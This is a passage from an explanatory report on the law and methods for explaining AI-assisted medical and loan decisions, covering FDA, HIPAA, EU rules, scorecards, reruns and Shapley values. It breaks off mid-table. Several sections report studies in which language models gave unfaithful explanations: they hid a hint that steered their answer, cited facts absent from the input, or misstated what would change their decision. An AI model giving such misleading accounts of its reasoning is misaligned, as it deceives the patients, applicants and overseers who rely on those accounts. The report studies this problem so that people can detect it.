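When software suggests a diagnosis, a US hospital usually doesn't have to tell the patient the reasons, because it has not refused the patient anything. The legal rules deal more with whether the doctor can judge the advice, what the hospital keeps in the medical record, and whether the software is safe. Some states have stricter rules. Since September 2025, for example, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the records the AI creates.

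None of these duties expressly covers reasoning traces. But one US rule on medical software depends on whether a doctor can see the basis for a recommendation, so hidden reasoning is more relevant here than in most of lending law.

### Advice that a doctor can check

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including much of the software that helps to diagnose or treat disease. Congress exempted some of this software in 2016. According to the non-binding guidance in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a tool is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

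1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as an ECG waveform.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

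Suppose the tool from the earlier example reads the breathless patient's notes and blood results and lists a clot in the lung as the first of three possible diagnoses. It can meet the first two criteria, because a single blood result counts as medical information. It would fail the first if it read the scan itself or analysed hourly oxygen readings, which the FDA treats as a pattern. Its ranked list meets the third criterion. A tool that names only one diagnosis fails the third, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria.

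The fourth criterion is the hardest to meet in an emergency department. The FDA considers a doctor unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation when the decision is critical and urgent, so a tool meant for such decisions fails the criterion however well it explains its recommendations. The agency's examples of regulated devices include software that detects sepsis or stroke from a patient's records and raises an alarm. A clot in the lung can kill within hours, so a tool that looks for one in emergency patients would very probably be a device too. A tool that produces the same list of diagnoses might not be regulated as a device in a clinic that sees patients who have been breathless for months.

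The FDA moved this limit on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth on 6 January 2026 and corrected some leftover wording on 29 January. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

The FDA is concerned about *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. A doctor may follow bad advice, or may fail to act because no alert appeared. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, even doctors with training in AI made less accurate diagnoses when a language model's advice contained deliberate errors.

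### Trace, summary or sources

The guidance has no separate rules for language models. Covington lists AI among the subjects the guidance leaves out, although the FDA mentions AI techniques as one approach a vendor might have to describe. A tool built on a language model therefore has to meet the same fourth criterion as any other tool.

The FDA recommends that the vendor meet it by stating the tool's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the information it needs. The vendor should also describe in plain language how the tool works, what data its developers relied on, and how it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the tool should show the relevant facts and point out anything missing or unexpected. The FDA expects all this even from complex or proprietary software, but it warns against "information overload" and wants the most important information first.

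| What the doctor sees | What it contributes | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning trace | The steps the model wrote for this patient | Study results, a usable length, and any influence the model did not write down |
| Reasoning summary | A shorter account of those steps, if one arrives | Study results, and any doubts or corrections the summary dropped |
| Cited test results and guidelines | Facts and sources that the doctor can open and check | Study results, and a warning about missing data |

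Cited sources come closest to what the FDA describes. One of its examples of exempt software ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies. The tool identifies the studies that best match the patient and gives the doctor the full reports. A similar tool for depression is a regulated device because it does neither.

A trace would be a poor substitute. It could help a doctor understand how the tool applied a guideline to this patient, which the FDA considers useful. But an independent review requires the doctor to compare the recommendation with the patient and the medical evidence, not just read the trace. The trace may also omit what influenced the answer, as the hint experiments showed.

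Vendors that build on a rented language model face a more serious difficulty. Another of the FDA's examples is a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It counts as a device partly because doctors are not told enough about those cases to judge whether the results apply to their own patients, and cannot see which variables most influenced a recommendation. A vendor that rents a general-purpose model cannot describe its training data in that much detail. It could instead test the finished tool on hospital patients and describe those patients. The FDA accepts alternative approaches that let a professional review the basis for a recommendation, but its guidance does not make clear whether this one would be enough.

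The key variables are also difficult to identify, because a language model's own list of them may not match the ones that influenced its recommendation. A vendor would need to test such lists before presenting them as the basis for a recommendation.

A tool that fails the test can still be sold, but its manufacturer has to follow the device rules, which for many products include FDA review before sale. Vendors judge for themselves whether a product is exempt, and the FDA does not have to confirm that judgment. A hospital buying a tool that the vendor considers exempt should therefore ask how the tool meets the fourth criterion.

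### A label that is about to disappear

Another federal rule gives hospitals some of the same information until 28 December 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies software for electronic health records. Certification is voluntary for software companies, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to the law firm Mintz in *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

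Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give its users 31 *source attributes*. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on hospital AI, says they cover who built and funded the tool, its purpose, known risks, training data and performance, and how the developer maintains it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. The attributes describe a product as a whole, so they would not explain why it suggested a clot in a particular patient.

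In December 2025, ONC proposed to "fully remove" these requirements, which it calls the AI "model card" (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). It adopted that part of the proposal on 26 October 2026, but the final rule removes only 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, compared with 34 in the draft. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that developers will no longer have to display the attributes, keep them up to date or undergo certification checks on how they manage risk. The rule takes effect on 28 December, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

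ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal non-discrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software. This seems the better argument, because a doctor treating patients has little use for a description of training data, but a hospital committee can compare it with the hospital's own patients before buying the tool.

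Nonalgorithmic slightly overstates the loss when it concludes that, for many tools outside the FDA's review, only the non-discrimination rule remains. A vendor that wants to stay outside device regulation still has good reason to describe its data and test results, because the FDA's fourth criterion calls for much the same information. But no federal agency routinely checks whether the vendor has done so. The blog sensibly advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again whenever the vendor changes the model.

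### What US hospitals have to keep

US hospitals keep their records under several sets of rules, none of them written for language models.

| Record | Source of the duty | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Medical record | Conditions for taking part in Medicare | Five years; state law often requires longer |
| Logs of activity in systems with patient data | HIPAA's security rule | None stated for the logs themselves |
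| Security policies, and any action or assessment that the security rule says to document | HIPAA's security rule | Six years from creation, or from when a policy was last in effect |
| Checks on decision tools for discrimination | Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act | None stated |

The Medicare conditions require the medical record to justify the patient's admission, support the diagnosis and describe the patient's progress. The person responsible for each entry must date, time and authenticate it. If a doctor orders a scan because of breathlessness and an abnormal blood result, those findings support the decision even if software pointed them out first. A model's intermediate text does not support a diagnosis in the same way, because it contains no new observation of the patient.

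HIPAA, the federal law on health information, requires hospitals to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that hold electronic patient data. An ordinary log of who opened which record and when can meet this duty without capturing any of the model's reasoning. Lawyers disagree about whether HIPAA's six-year retention period extends to raw logs. Keeping the logs for six years avoids the dispute and helps if a patient sues several years after treatment.

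The non-discrimination rule applies to hospitals that receive federal money, which is almost all of them. They must make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination. A conventional risk score has a fixed list of inputs that the hospital can check. A language model that reads whole clinical notes receives the patient's age and sex almost every time, and often race or disability as well, so a cautious hospital would treat nearly every such tool as covered. The source attributes gave hospitals one of the easier ways to comply, because they included information on how developers had tested a tool on different groups. ONC is removing these attributes while relying on the non-discrimination rule.

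### Whether patients can obtain the AI's summary

Under HIPAA's privacy rule, patients can get copies of their health information in the *designated record set*. The set includes medical and billing records and any other records that the hospital uses, even in part, to make decisions about patients. Whether it includes a reasoning summary depends mostly on what the hospital does with the summary.

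If a doctor reads the summary before deciding on a scan, the hospital has very likely used it to make a decision about the patient. The patient should be able to get a copy, even if the summary is stored outside the main record. If only the software team sees it while checking the tool's quality, the hospital has a good argument for leaving it out of the records patients can request, because federal guidance excludes records used only for quality improvement and similar business purposes. That argument is weaker for employer health plans.

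HIPAA also requires hospitals to provide information in a readable form, but they cannot do this for an encrypted reasoning block without the model provider's key. As with health plans, it is unsettled whether a patient could require the hospital to ask the provider to decrypt it.

Hospitals will soon have less time to work this out. They currently have 30 days to answer a request for records and can take one 30-day extension (the law firm Quarles, 2026, *Summer May Be Winding Down, But the HIPAA Right of Access Initiative*). A rule announced in November 2026, almost six years after the first proposal (Alder, 2026, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*), cuts the first period to 15 days. Publication is planned for 19 November, and hospitals would have to comply 240 days later, in mid-July 2027 (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). The rule also defines an electronic health record to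 include information that clinicians and their staff create, gather, manage or consult. A summary that a doctor has consulted fits that definition well.

Regulators enforce these deadlines. In August 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services announced its 55th enforcement action over patients' access to their records (HHS, 2026). Before switching summaries on, a hospital should therefore decide whether doctors will see them. If they will, the hospital should store the exact text shown on screen and expect patients to read it, including any remark that a patient seems anxious or unreliable.

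### European device files and emergency triage

EU law has no equivalent of the FDA's fourth criterion. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment decisions is normally a device, even if a doctor can check every recommendation. Such software is at least class IIa, the second-lowest risk class, and is classed higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. For devices in class IIa or above, an independent organisation called a notified body assesses the manufacturer or the product before sale.

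The manufacturer must keep technical documentation for at least ten years after it sells the last device. The documentation covers the product's purpose, design and risks, how the manufacturer tested the software, and the clinical evidence. If a company builds a clot-detection tool around a general-purpose language model, that company is the manufacturer, and normally the model provider is not, because it sells the model with no medical purpose. The manufacturer therefore has to document a component whose training and reasoning it cannot inspect. If the provider retires the model, the manufacturer must test a replacement and may need the notified body's approval again.

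A hospital can build its own tool for use on its own patients without going through a notified body, but it must justify why no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs. It must also document the tool's design, manufacture and performance, though this documentation doesn't have to include the model's reasoning about individual patients.

The AI Act treats most AI medical devices that need assessment by a notified body as high-risk, and the rules for them apply from the later of the two postponed dates. But Annex III separately lists systems that triage emergency patients, and the rules for those apply from the earlier date, in December 2027. Article 86 gives patients a right to an explanation only for systems listed in Annex III.

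If a triage tool places the breathless patient behind five others and the patient gets worse while waiting, the patient could, once the rules apply, ask the hospital what part the tool played and which findings determined the priority. Article 86 would not help if a different tool had missed the clot on a scan, though the consequences might be just as serious. The patient would still have a right to the medical record. In a 2023 case between a patient and a dentist (C-307/22), the EU's Court of Justice held that a first copy is free, and that patients can have complete documents where they need them to understand and check their data. That ruling would probably cover a stored AI summary.

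### A sepsis alert that the doctor overrides

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Suppose a patient in a US hospital had a hip replacement yesterday. At 02:10 a monitoring tool raises an alert and recommends antibiotics. A language model wrote the accompanying text, which cites a fast heart rate, a temperature of 38.1°C, a raised white cell count and "rising lactate". Lactate, a substance in the blood, often increases in sepsis.

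The doctor examines the patient and decides that pain and recent surgery explain the findings. The laboratory record contains only one lactate result, and it is normal. A useful note could read:

> 02:30. The sepsis alert fired at 02:10. The patient is alert, the wound is clean and the chest is clear. Blood pressure is 128/74 and pain is 8/10. The heart rate of 112, temperature and white cell count fit the first day after surgery with poor pain control. The sepsis alert cites rising lactate, but the only result is 1.4 (normal). I am not starting antibiotics. I have given pain relief and will repeat lactate and review at 04:00. I will treat for sepsis if blood pressure falls, lactate goes above 2 or the patient becomes confused.

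The note records what the doctor found, why that led to a different conclusion, and what would change the plan. The nurse or the next doctor can act on it without knowing anything about the software. The same standard should apply when a doctor agrees with an alert. The Federation of State Medical Boards advised in 2024 that doctors who follow an AI's recommendation should be able to give their own reasons for doing so.

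The doctor should not paste the tool's explanation into the note. A later reader could not tell whether the doctor had checked the lactate or just copied the sentence, and the false statement would become part of the patient's history, where another doctor or AI tool might rely on it. The note should also leave out guesses about why the tool made the mistake and any explanation the doctor later gets from a chatbot. The false lactate claim should go into a safety report, so that the hospital and the vendor can find out whether other patients are affected.

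The system log holds the details that would clutter the note:

- the time the tool raised the alert, and when the doctor opened it;
- the test results and vital signs the tool received, with their times, and any that were missing;
- the exact recommendation and explanation on the screen;
- the versions of the tool and the language model, and the alert threshold;
- the doctor's response, the reason selected from the menu, and the time.

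From these entries, an investigator can establish that the model had received only one lactate result but described it as a rise. A reasoning trace might suggest how the error arose, but the investigator can prove the error without it.

Doctors cannot write a full note about every alert if a ward produces dozens in a night. A hospital could reasonably let them pick from a menu for repeated or obviously false alarms, and require a note when they decide not to treat a life-threatening condition. Hospitals mostly have to decide such details themselves. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on the responsible use of AI, but it deals mainly with governance, monitoring and safety reporting.

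If the patient does turn out to have sepsis, the override will probably be central to any lawsuit. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to side with a patient whose radiologist had missed an abnormality if an AI system had detected it. Telling jurors the system's error rate weakened this effect. The hospital should therefore keep track of how often its sepsis alerts are wrong. It should put that figure in its monitoring records, with the period and patients it covers, because the doctor is unlikely to have it at 02:30.

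Hospitals, like insurers, can also count overrides across many cases. Nonalgorithmic gives figures from a Medicare pilot that uses AI to screen requests for treatment. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians who reviewed the rest raised the share to 84%. They therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). A hospital whose doctors overrode 58% of sepsis alerts would know that something was wrong, but not whether the fault lay with the tool or the doctors. To find out, it would have to check how many of the patients whose alerts were overridden went on to develop sepsis.

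## Finding the reasons without the trace

A bank can find out why it refused a loan even if it never sees the model's reasoning. It can use the language model only to read documents and make the decision with a scorecard, so that the reasons can be calculated from the score with simple arithmetic. Or it can let the model recommend an outcome, then change one item in the file at a time and rerun the model to see whether the recommendation changes. A scorecard gives exact answers but suits only decisions that a bank can reduce to points. Rerunning works for almost any decision, including a suggested diagnosis, but its answers have a margin of error.

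### Letting a scorecard decide

In the scorecard design, the language model extracts facts from the applicant's documents, such as monthly income, debt payments and the start date of a job, and cites the page and line for each. A program or an employee checks the facts against the documents, and a published formula converts the facts into points. The bank refuses applicants whose total is too low.

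Suppose a bank with a passing score of 180 refuses the US applicant from the earlier example. The applicant's debt payments of $2,300, or 46% of income, earn only 15 points. To find the reasons for the refusal, the bank compares the applicant's points for each factor with one of the two averages acceptable under the CFPB's commentary.

| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Points lost | Average, all applicants | Points lost |
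|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments as a share of income | 15 | 40 | 25 | 48 | 33 |
| Use of credit card limits | 22 | 34 | 12 | 58 | 36 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 36 | 6 | 40 | 10 |
| Time in current job | 25 | 30 | 5 | 33 | 8 |
| Record of paying on time | 50 | 45 | −5 | 52 | 2 |
| Total | 142 | 185 | 43 | 231 | 89 |

This applicant lost the most points on debt payments when compared with applicants who just passed, and narrowly the most on card use when compared with all applicants. These are the top two factors in both rankings, so the notice could name both. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) favour a comparison close to the passing score, because a notice should show applicants where they fell short of qualifying.

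These reasons meet the legal standard almost automatically, because they are the factors the formula scored. The bank can also recalculate them years later, even if the language model is no longer available.

Some evidence suggests that language models are poor at the scoring itself. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) tested four small open-weight models on predicting loan repayment from applicants' data. The models scored between 0.59 and 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Larger models may well do better.

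A simple formula has a drawback too, since it may predict defaults less accurately. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two conventional models, a simple formula and a more complex model built from decision trees, on 39,239 loans from the online lender LendingClub. The formula scored about 29 and the tree-based model about 40 on a standard 100-point measure of how well a model separates defaulters from other borrowers. A bank that chooses the simple formula for its clear reasons may therefore refuse more people who would have repaid.

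### Errors and judgements before the arithmetic

A scorecard explains only how the facts are scored once they are entered. Suppose the applicant really pays $1,900 a month toward debt, but the language model counted a $400 car loan twice because it appears on both the application and the credit report. The true debt payments are 38% of income. If this bank gives 55 points for any share below 40%, the correct total is 182, and the applicant should have passed. The notice would name debt payments as the factor the formula scored, but the refusal would rest on a mistake. An applicant who read only "debt payments" might miss it, while one who saw the model's monthly figure of $2,300 could find it much more easily.

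Even if the model gets each of ten facts right 98% of the time, about 18% of files will contain at least one error, assuming the errors are independent. The bank could have staff check every fact in the failing files before it sends the notices, and also check a random sample of the files that pass.

The model's judgement can also affect the facts that go into the formula. Suppose an applicant receives an extra $900 a month. The applicant passes if the model labels the money "rent from a lodger", which the formula counts as income, but fails if the model labels it "gift from a relative", which the formula doesn't count. The table above would then give debt payments as the main reason for the failure, even though the label decided the outcome. The bank has to record the label, check it, and include the uncounted income among the reasons.

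Free-text fields are even riskier. A bank might ask the model to read an employer's letter and rate the applicant's job security from 1 to 5. The rating enters the formula as a fact, and "job security" could then appear on a notice without anyone knowing why the model gave a 2.

Narrower questions help, such as whether the letter mentions a permanent contract. The bank could find the fields that call for judgement by having two employees separately fill in the form for the same 200 files. An officer should decide the fields on which the employees often disagree, and write down why.

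### Changing one item and running the file again

If the model itself recommends refusal, the bank has no points to rank. It can instead measure how much each item in the file changes the model's recommendation. Let r₁ be the share of runs that end in refusal with the item in the file, and r₀ the share without it. The effect of the item is

D = r₁ − r₀.

A D of 0 means that the item makes no difference, and a D of 1 that the model always refuses with it and never without it. The bank needs many runs because the output varies. With n runs of each version, the 95% margin of error is roughly

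1.96 × √[(r₁(1 − r₁) + r₀(1 − r₀)) / n].

Suppose the applicant's file contains the note from the earlier example about last year's refusal. The bank runs the original file and four altered versions 100 times each.

| Version of the file | Refusals in 100 runs | Effect (D), in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82 | – | – |
| Debt payments lowered to $1,900 | 12 | 70 | 60 to 80 |
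| $900 shown as rent from a lodger | 17 | 65 | 54 to 76 |
| Note about last year's refusal removed | 31 | 51 | 39 to 63 |
| Surname changed | 79 | 3 | −8 to 14 |

The debts, the uncounted income and the old refusal all had large effects, so a careful bank would name all three in the notice. The effects add up to far more than 82 points because they depend on one another. For example, the note matters most when the debts are already high.

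The test only partly explains why a particular applicant was refused. The model refuses 82 times in 100 with the note and would refuse 31 times in 100 without it, so the note accounts for at least 51 of the 82 refusals, or 62%. This applicant would therefore more likely than not have got a favourable recommendation without the note.

With fewer runs, the bank could detect that the note had an effect but could not rank it against other reasons. If the bank ran each version ten times and got eight refusals with the note and three without, the estimated effect would be 50 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 12 to 88.

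The surname result is largely inconclusive because the test cannot rule out an effect of 14 points, which would be serious. The bank would need about 3,000 runs of each version to narrow the margin of error to 2 points.

The original file also produced 18 approvals. In a study described below, models' decisions were unstable mainly in borderline cases, where a refusal is partly due to chance. A lender can't give chance as a reason on a notice. A bank could run every application a few times at the start and send any file with mixed results to an officer.

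### Many files instead of many runs

For influences such as race, it makes more sense to test thousands of files than to run one file thousands of times. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real US mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They made a second version of each by replacing the neighbourhood's data with data from a mostly White neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area, leaving the applicant's own finances unchanged. Four small open-weight models then approved or denied each version and chose reasons from the nine standard codes that US mortgage lenders report.

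Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York but 34.0% of the same applications with the other neighbourhood's data.

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, denied the original and altered applications at almost the same rate but gave different reasons. When it denied both versions of a New York application from a Hispanic neighbourhood, it cited "Other" for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the altered files. A bank that compared only refusal rates would have found almost nothing wrong with this model, even though applicants from Hispanic neighbourhoods would have received far more refusals with no usable reason.

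The researchers also told the models to ignore the neighbourhood or to act as fair-lending examiners. These instructions did not reliably narrow the gap and sometimes widened it.

The study probably overstates what a bank would find. The prompts included the minority share of the neighbourhood's population, which few banks would knowingly give a model, and left out credit scores and savings, so the models had little other information to use. Larger commercial models may also behave differently. But a bank can use the same method on its own files and model.

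### Testing a diagnosis

A hospital can test a diagnostic tool in much the same way. For example, it can remove the breathless patient's remark about a relative's clot, run the case again, and record how often the tool still ranks a clot first. Nobody would do this while the patient waits, but the test would be useful before the hospital buys the tool or after an error.

The tester has to record the scores of competing diagnoses as well as the first one. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) removed one kind of evidence at a time and had models score the same list of diagnoses again. Removing a mention of myasthenia gravis, a muscle-weakening disease, from the patient's history cut the tested diagnosis's lead by 9.5 points in one case and 6.1 in another.

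Skin findings worked differently. In two groups of cases where models seemed to rely on them heavily, removing them changed the scores strongly about 30% of the time. The diagnosis's own score fell in only about 5% of cases, while in about 45% the skin findings had been lowering the score of a rival diagnosis.

### Items that work together

Changing one item at a time can miss a cause. Suppose a model penalises applicants who have either a recent missed payment or a recent bankruptcy, and this applicant has both. Removing either one alone leaves the penalty in place, so each test gives a D of 0, although the two items together caused the refusal. The bank can detect this by removing items in pairs, but ten items make 45 pairs to test.

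*Shapley values* are a more systematic way to divide the credit. They come from game theory, where they split a team's winnings among its members. The method compares the applicant with a reference applicant, often one the bank approved, and switches the factors from the reference's values to the applicant's one by one. The value of a factor is the average change in the score when its turn comes, over every possible order:

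φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of factors, and the sum runs over every set S of factors that leaves out factor i. v(S) is the score when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. For a language model, v could be the refusal rate over repeated runs. In the example with the two penalties, the missed payment and the bankruptcy would each get half the credit.

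Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons for refusal notices with a version of this method. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which it leaves out the reasons most useful to the applicant. A short credit history and high card use together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley values split the 4 points equally between credit history and card use, giving each 2, so a notice with two reasons would name the missed payments and the applications. But correcting the card use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the card figure was a mistake, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

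Overlapping inputs cause two further problems. First, to calculate the values, the bank has to score imaginary applicants made by mixing two people's data. If income, debt payments and the debt-to-income share are separate inputs, many of these applicants will have figures that contradict each other, and nobody knows whether the model's scores for impossible files help explain its scores for real ones. Second, overlapping inputs split the credit. If a file shows the same weakness in three ways, each may get about a third, and all three may drop off the list of main reasons. The Wells Fargo procedure reduces the second problem by grouping related inputs into one factor.

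Different methods can also rank a model's inputs differently. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, explained a conventional credit model with Shapley values and with LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one case. The two methods shared 80% of their ten most important inputs but agreed only weakly on the order. Since a notice has room for about four reasons, the choice of method could change which ones it lists.

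### Meeting the legal standard

The CFPB's commentary does not mention rerunning a file or Shapley values, so a bank that relies on a language model's recommendation would have to argue that its tests identify the factors that actually contributed most. Reruns support that argument fairly well because they measure what changed the outcome. Shapley values support it only if "contributed most" means accounting for the largest share of the difference from a reference applicant, and Shanklin and colleagues point out that the rules do not require that definition.

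Both methods still require choosing what to compare the applicant with. Lowering the debt payments to $1,900 brought them under the bank's 40% limit, but lowering them only to $2,250 might have changed nothing and made the debts look irrelevant. The commentary's comparison with applicants who just passed is a sensible guide here too.

The bank also needs a rule for how large an effect makes an item a principal reason, and it should set the rule before it sees any results. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a study of unexpected model behaviour, treated a change to the prompt as having an effect if the rate of the behaviour moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the rate moved by at most 15. The note about last year's refusal had an effect of 51 points, which would only just qualify, and the range for that estimate extends well below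 50. These thresholds are researchers' conventions, and a bank that left out a reason with a 45-point effect would have trouble defending the omission.

### Unrealistic files, cost and new models

An altered file must be one the bank could really receive. If the bank deletes the applicant's income, the model may recommend refusal because the file is incomplete. If it changes the salary on the application form but not on the payslips, the model may suspect fraud. In medicine, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) warns that an explanation may have little clinical use if the diagnosis changes only after an implausible or excessive alteration. It is safer to borrow values from real files, as Agarwal and colleagues did with neighbourhoods, and to change every document that mentions the item.

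A change can also do more than the tester intended. Deleting a note, for example, shortens the file and may alter its tone. Karvonen and colleagues screened out experiments that changed several things at once, and cases where trivial rewording changed the output for no apparent reason. A bank could replace the note with a neutral one of the same length and try several wordings. If the effect disappears with a different wording, the bank has not found the reason.

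These tests are affordable for one disputed refusal but expensive for every refusal. Karvonen and colleagues give the price of Claude Opus as $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At that price, a run with 10,000 tokens of documents and 1,200 tokens of output costs 8 cents, and the 500 runs in the example would cost $40. A bank that refuses 5,000 applicants a month would spend $200,000 a month. Running each version ten times would cut that to $20,000, and the bank could then spend more on the unclear cases.

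Shapley values take about as much computation. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) estimated them for language models on a loan dataset with 21 inputs. With 4 random orderings and 5 reference profiles, they needed about 4 × (21 + 1) × 5 = 440 model calls for each applicant. Sampling the orderings is a shortcut, since 21 inputs have far too many orderings to try them all. A bank whose model gives different answers to the same input would also have to repeat the calls.

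A test result describes one model with one set of instructions. If the provider replaces the model, the note about last year's refusal might stop mattering or might matter more. The bank should therefore test a disputed refusal soon after it happens, because the model may no longer be available by the time of a lawsuit. It should also run a fixed set of test files whenever it changes the model or the prompt, and ideally every month, since the provider might change the model behind an undated name without the bank noticing. If the bank uses a scorecard, a new language model doesn't change the points, so the bank only has to recheck how accurately the model reads documents.

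### Checking the reasons a model gives

The easiest method is to have the model state its reasons in the answer. In the example, it might cite the debt payments and the uncounted income but leave out the note about last year's refusal. Both stated reasons are in the file, and changing either item usually changes the outcome. The bank discovers that the note also affected the outcome only by removing it and running the file again. The model's statement is a justification, and the bank has to check whether the stated facts are in the file, whether changing them changes the outcome, and whether anything the model left out changes it too.

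Checking the stated reasons against the file is easy and catches some serious errors. One of the models that Agarwal and colleagues tested often cited credit history as a reason for denial, although the prompts contained no credit information. It did so for 52.6% of the Georgia applications from Black neighbourhoods and 45.9% of the versions with a White neighbourhood's data. A program could have rejected all of these reasons by looking for a credit record in the file.

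Studies that test what models' explanations are worth have reached mixed results. The most encouraging comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who gave 18 models short profiles of patients, employees and others and asked for a yes-or-no prediction with an explanation. Another model then predicted what the first would answer for a similar real case, with and without reading the explanation. They measured the benefit as

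(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

An explanation that raised accuracy from 80% to 86% would score 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contained information about how they decide. These explanations also scored higher than ones written by other models that had given the same answer. But between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predicting models about the next case. A bank with 5,000 refusals a month could not send out the models' explanations unchecked.

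Models are much worse at saying what would have changed their decision. This matters because the EU's Court of Justice has suggested that such information may be enough to explain a refusal. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to alter a case so that their own prediction would change. When the task was to predict a person's income, 97% of the alterations worked, but most went much further than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest change needed, only 36% worked. In the heart disease task, no model found the smallest change in more than 19% of cases.

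The researchers also reworded one model's prompt 50 times to check whether unstable predictions caused the failures. The predictions varied only in a narrow band near the boundary, so instability explained few of them. If a bank's model writes that it would have approved the loan at a salary of $5,750, the bank should run the file at that salary before telling the applicant.

In medicine, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 exam questions. They blanked out the parts of each question that the model's stated reasoning had used, one at a time. The answer changed for only about 10% of the reasoning steps. This suggests that the stated reasons were false, but only weakly, because a patient's other symptoms may support the same diagnosis. A second test gave stronger evidence. When the researchers added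 a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, the models chose that answer 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these tests, and the other two models almost never did.

Small models sometimes do no better than guessing when asked how an input affects their predictions. In the first study by AlMarri's group, which covered bankruptcies, loans and expiring licences, four models labelled each input's effect as positive, negative or neutral. Their labels matched the Shapley values for 25% to 57% of inputs on average, compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers suspect that the models relied on the names of the inputs, such as "profit" or "cash".

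A bank might also ask a language model to explain the decision of a conventional credit model. Geng and colleagues gave three commercial models an applicant's data and the predicted risk, and asked for the four most important of 24 inputs. On average, the models identified between 6% and 23% of the correct four. Choosing at random would give about 17%. With two worked examples in the prompt, the best result was 52%. But when the researchers supplied the correct ranking and asked the models to repeat it, they found only one error in 3,000 outputs, where a model wrote "two months" instead of "two years".

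It is therefore much safer to calculate the reasons first and have the model only put them into words, though it can still get them wrong. Pratama and Tseng gave a small, older model the four main factors behind a credit score and told it whether each one raised or lowered the risk. In one case they checked, it said three of the four had raised the risk when they had lowered it. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, found that newer models' explanations also contained plausible but false statements, more often for some groups of people than for others. When the prompt disclosed details such as sex or age, the models also explained less to some disadvantaged groups, or described them more negatively. Leaving those details out mostly removed this second problem.

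A US refusal notice only has to name the factors, so the bank can write one approved sentence for each and have ordinary software print the right ones. If the bank wants a longer letter, a program can check every factor and direction in the text against the calculated list before the bank sends it.

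## What belongs in the decision file

A *decision file* is everything a firm stores about one AI-assisted decision so that people can later explain and check it. A bank may have to defend refusing a loan after it has retired the model and the loan officer has left. None of the laws described above lists everything to store, so the bank has to build its own list from the four duties: giving reasons, answering later requests for an explanation, keeping records, and testing the system.

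### A refused loan on file

Suppose a language model recommends refusing the US applicant from the earlier examples, and a bank officer decides to refuse. The bank then reruns the file to find out what drove the model's recommendation.

| Field | Entry | Duty it serves |
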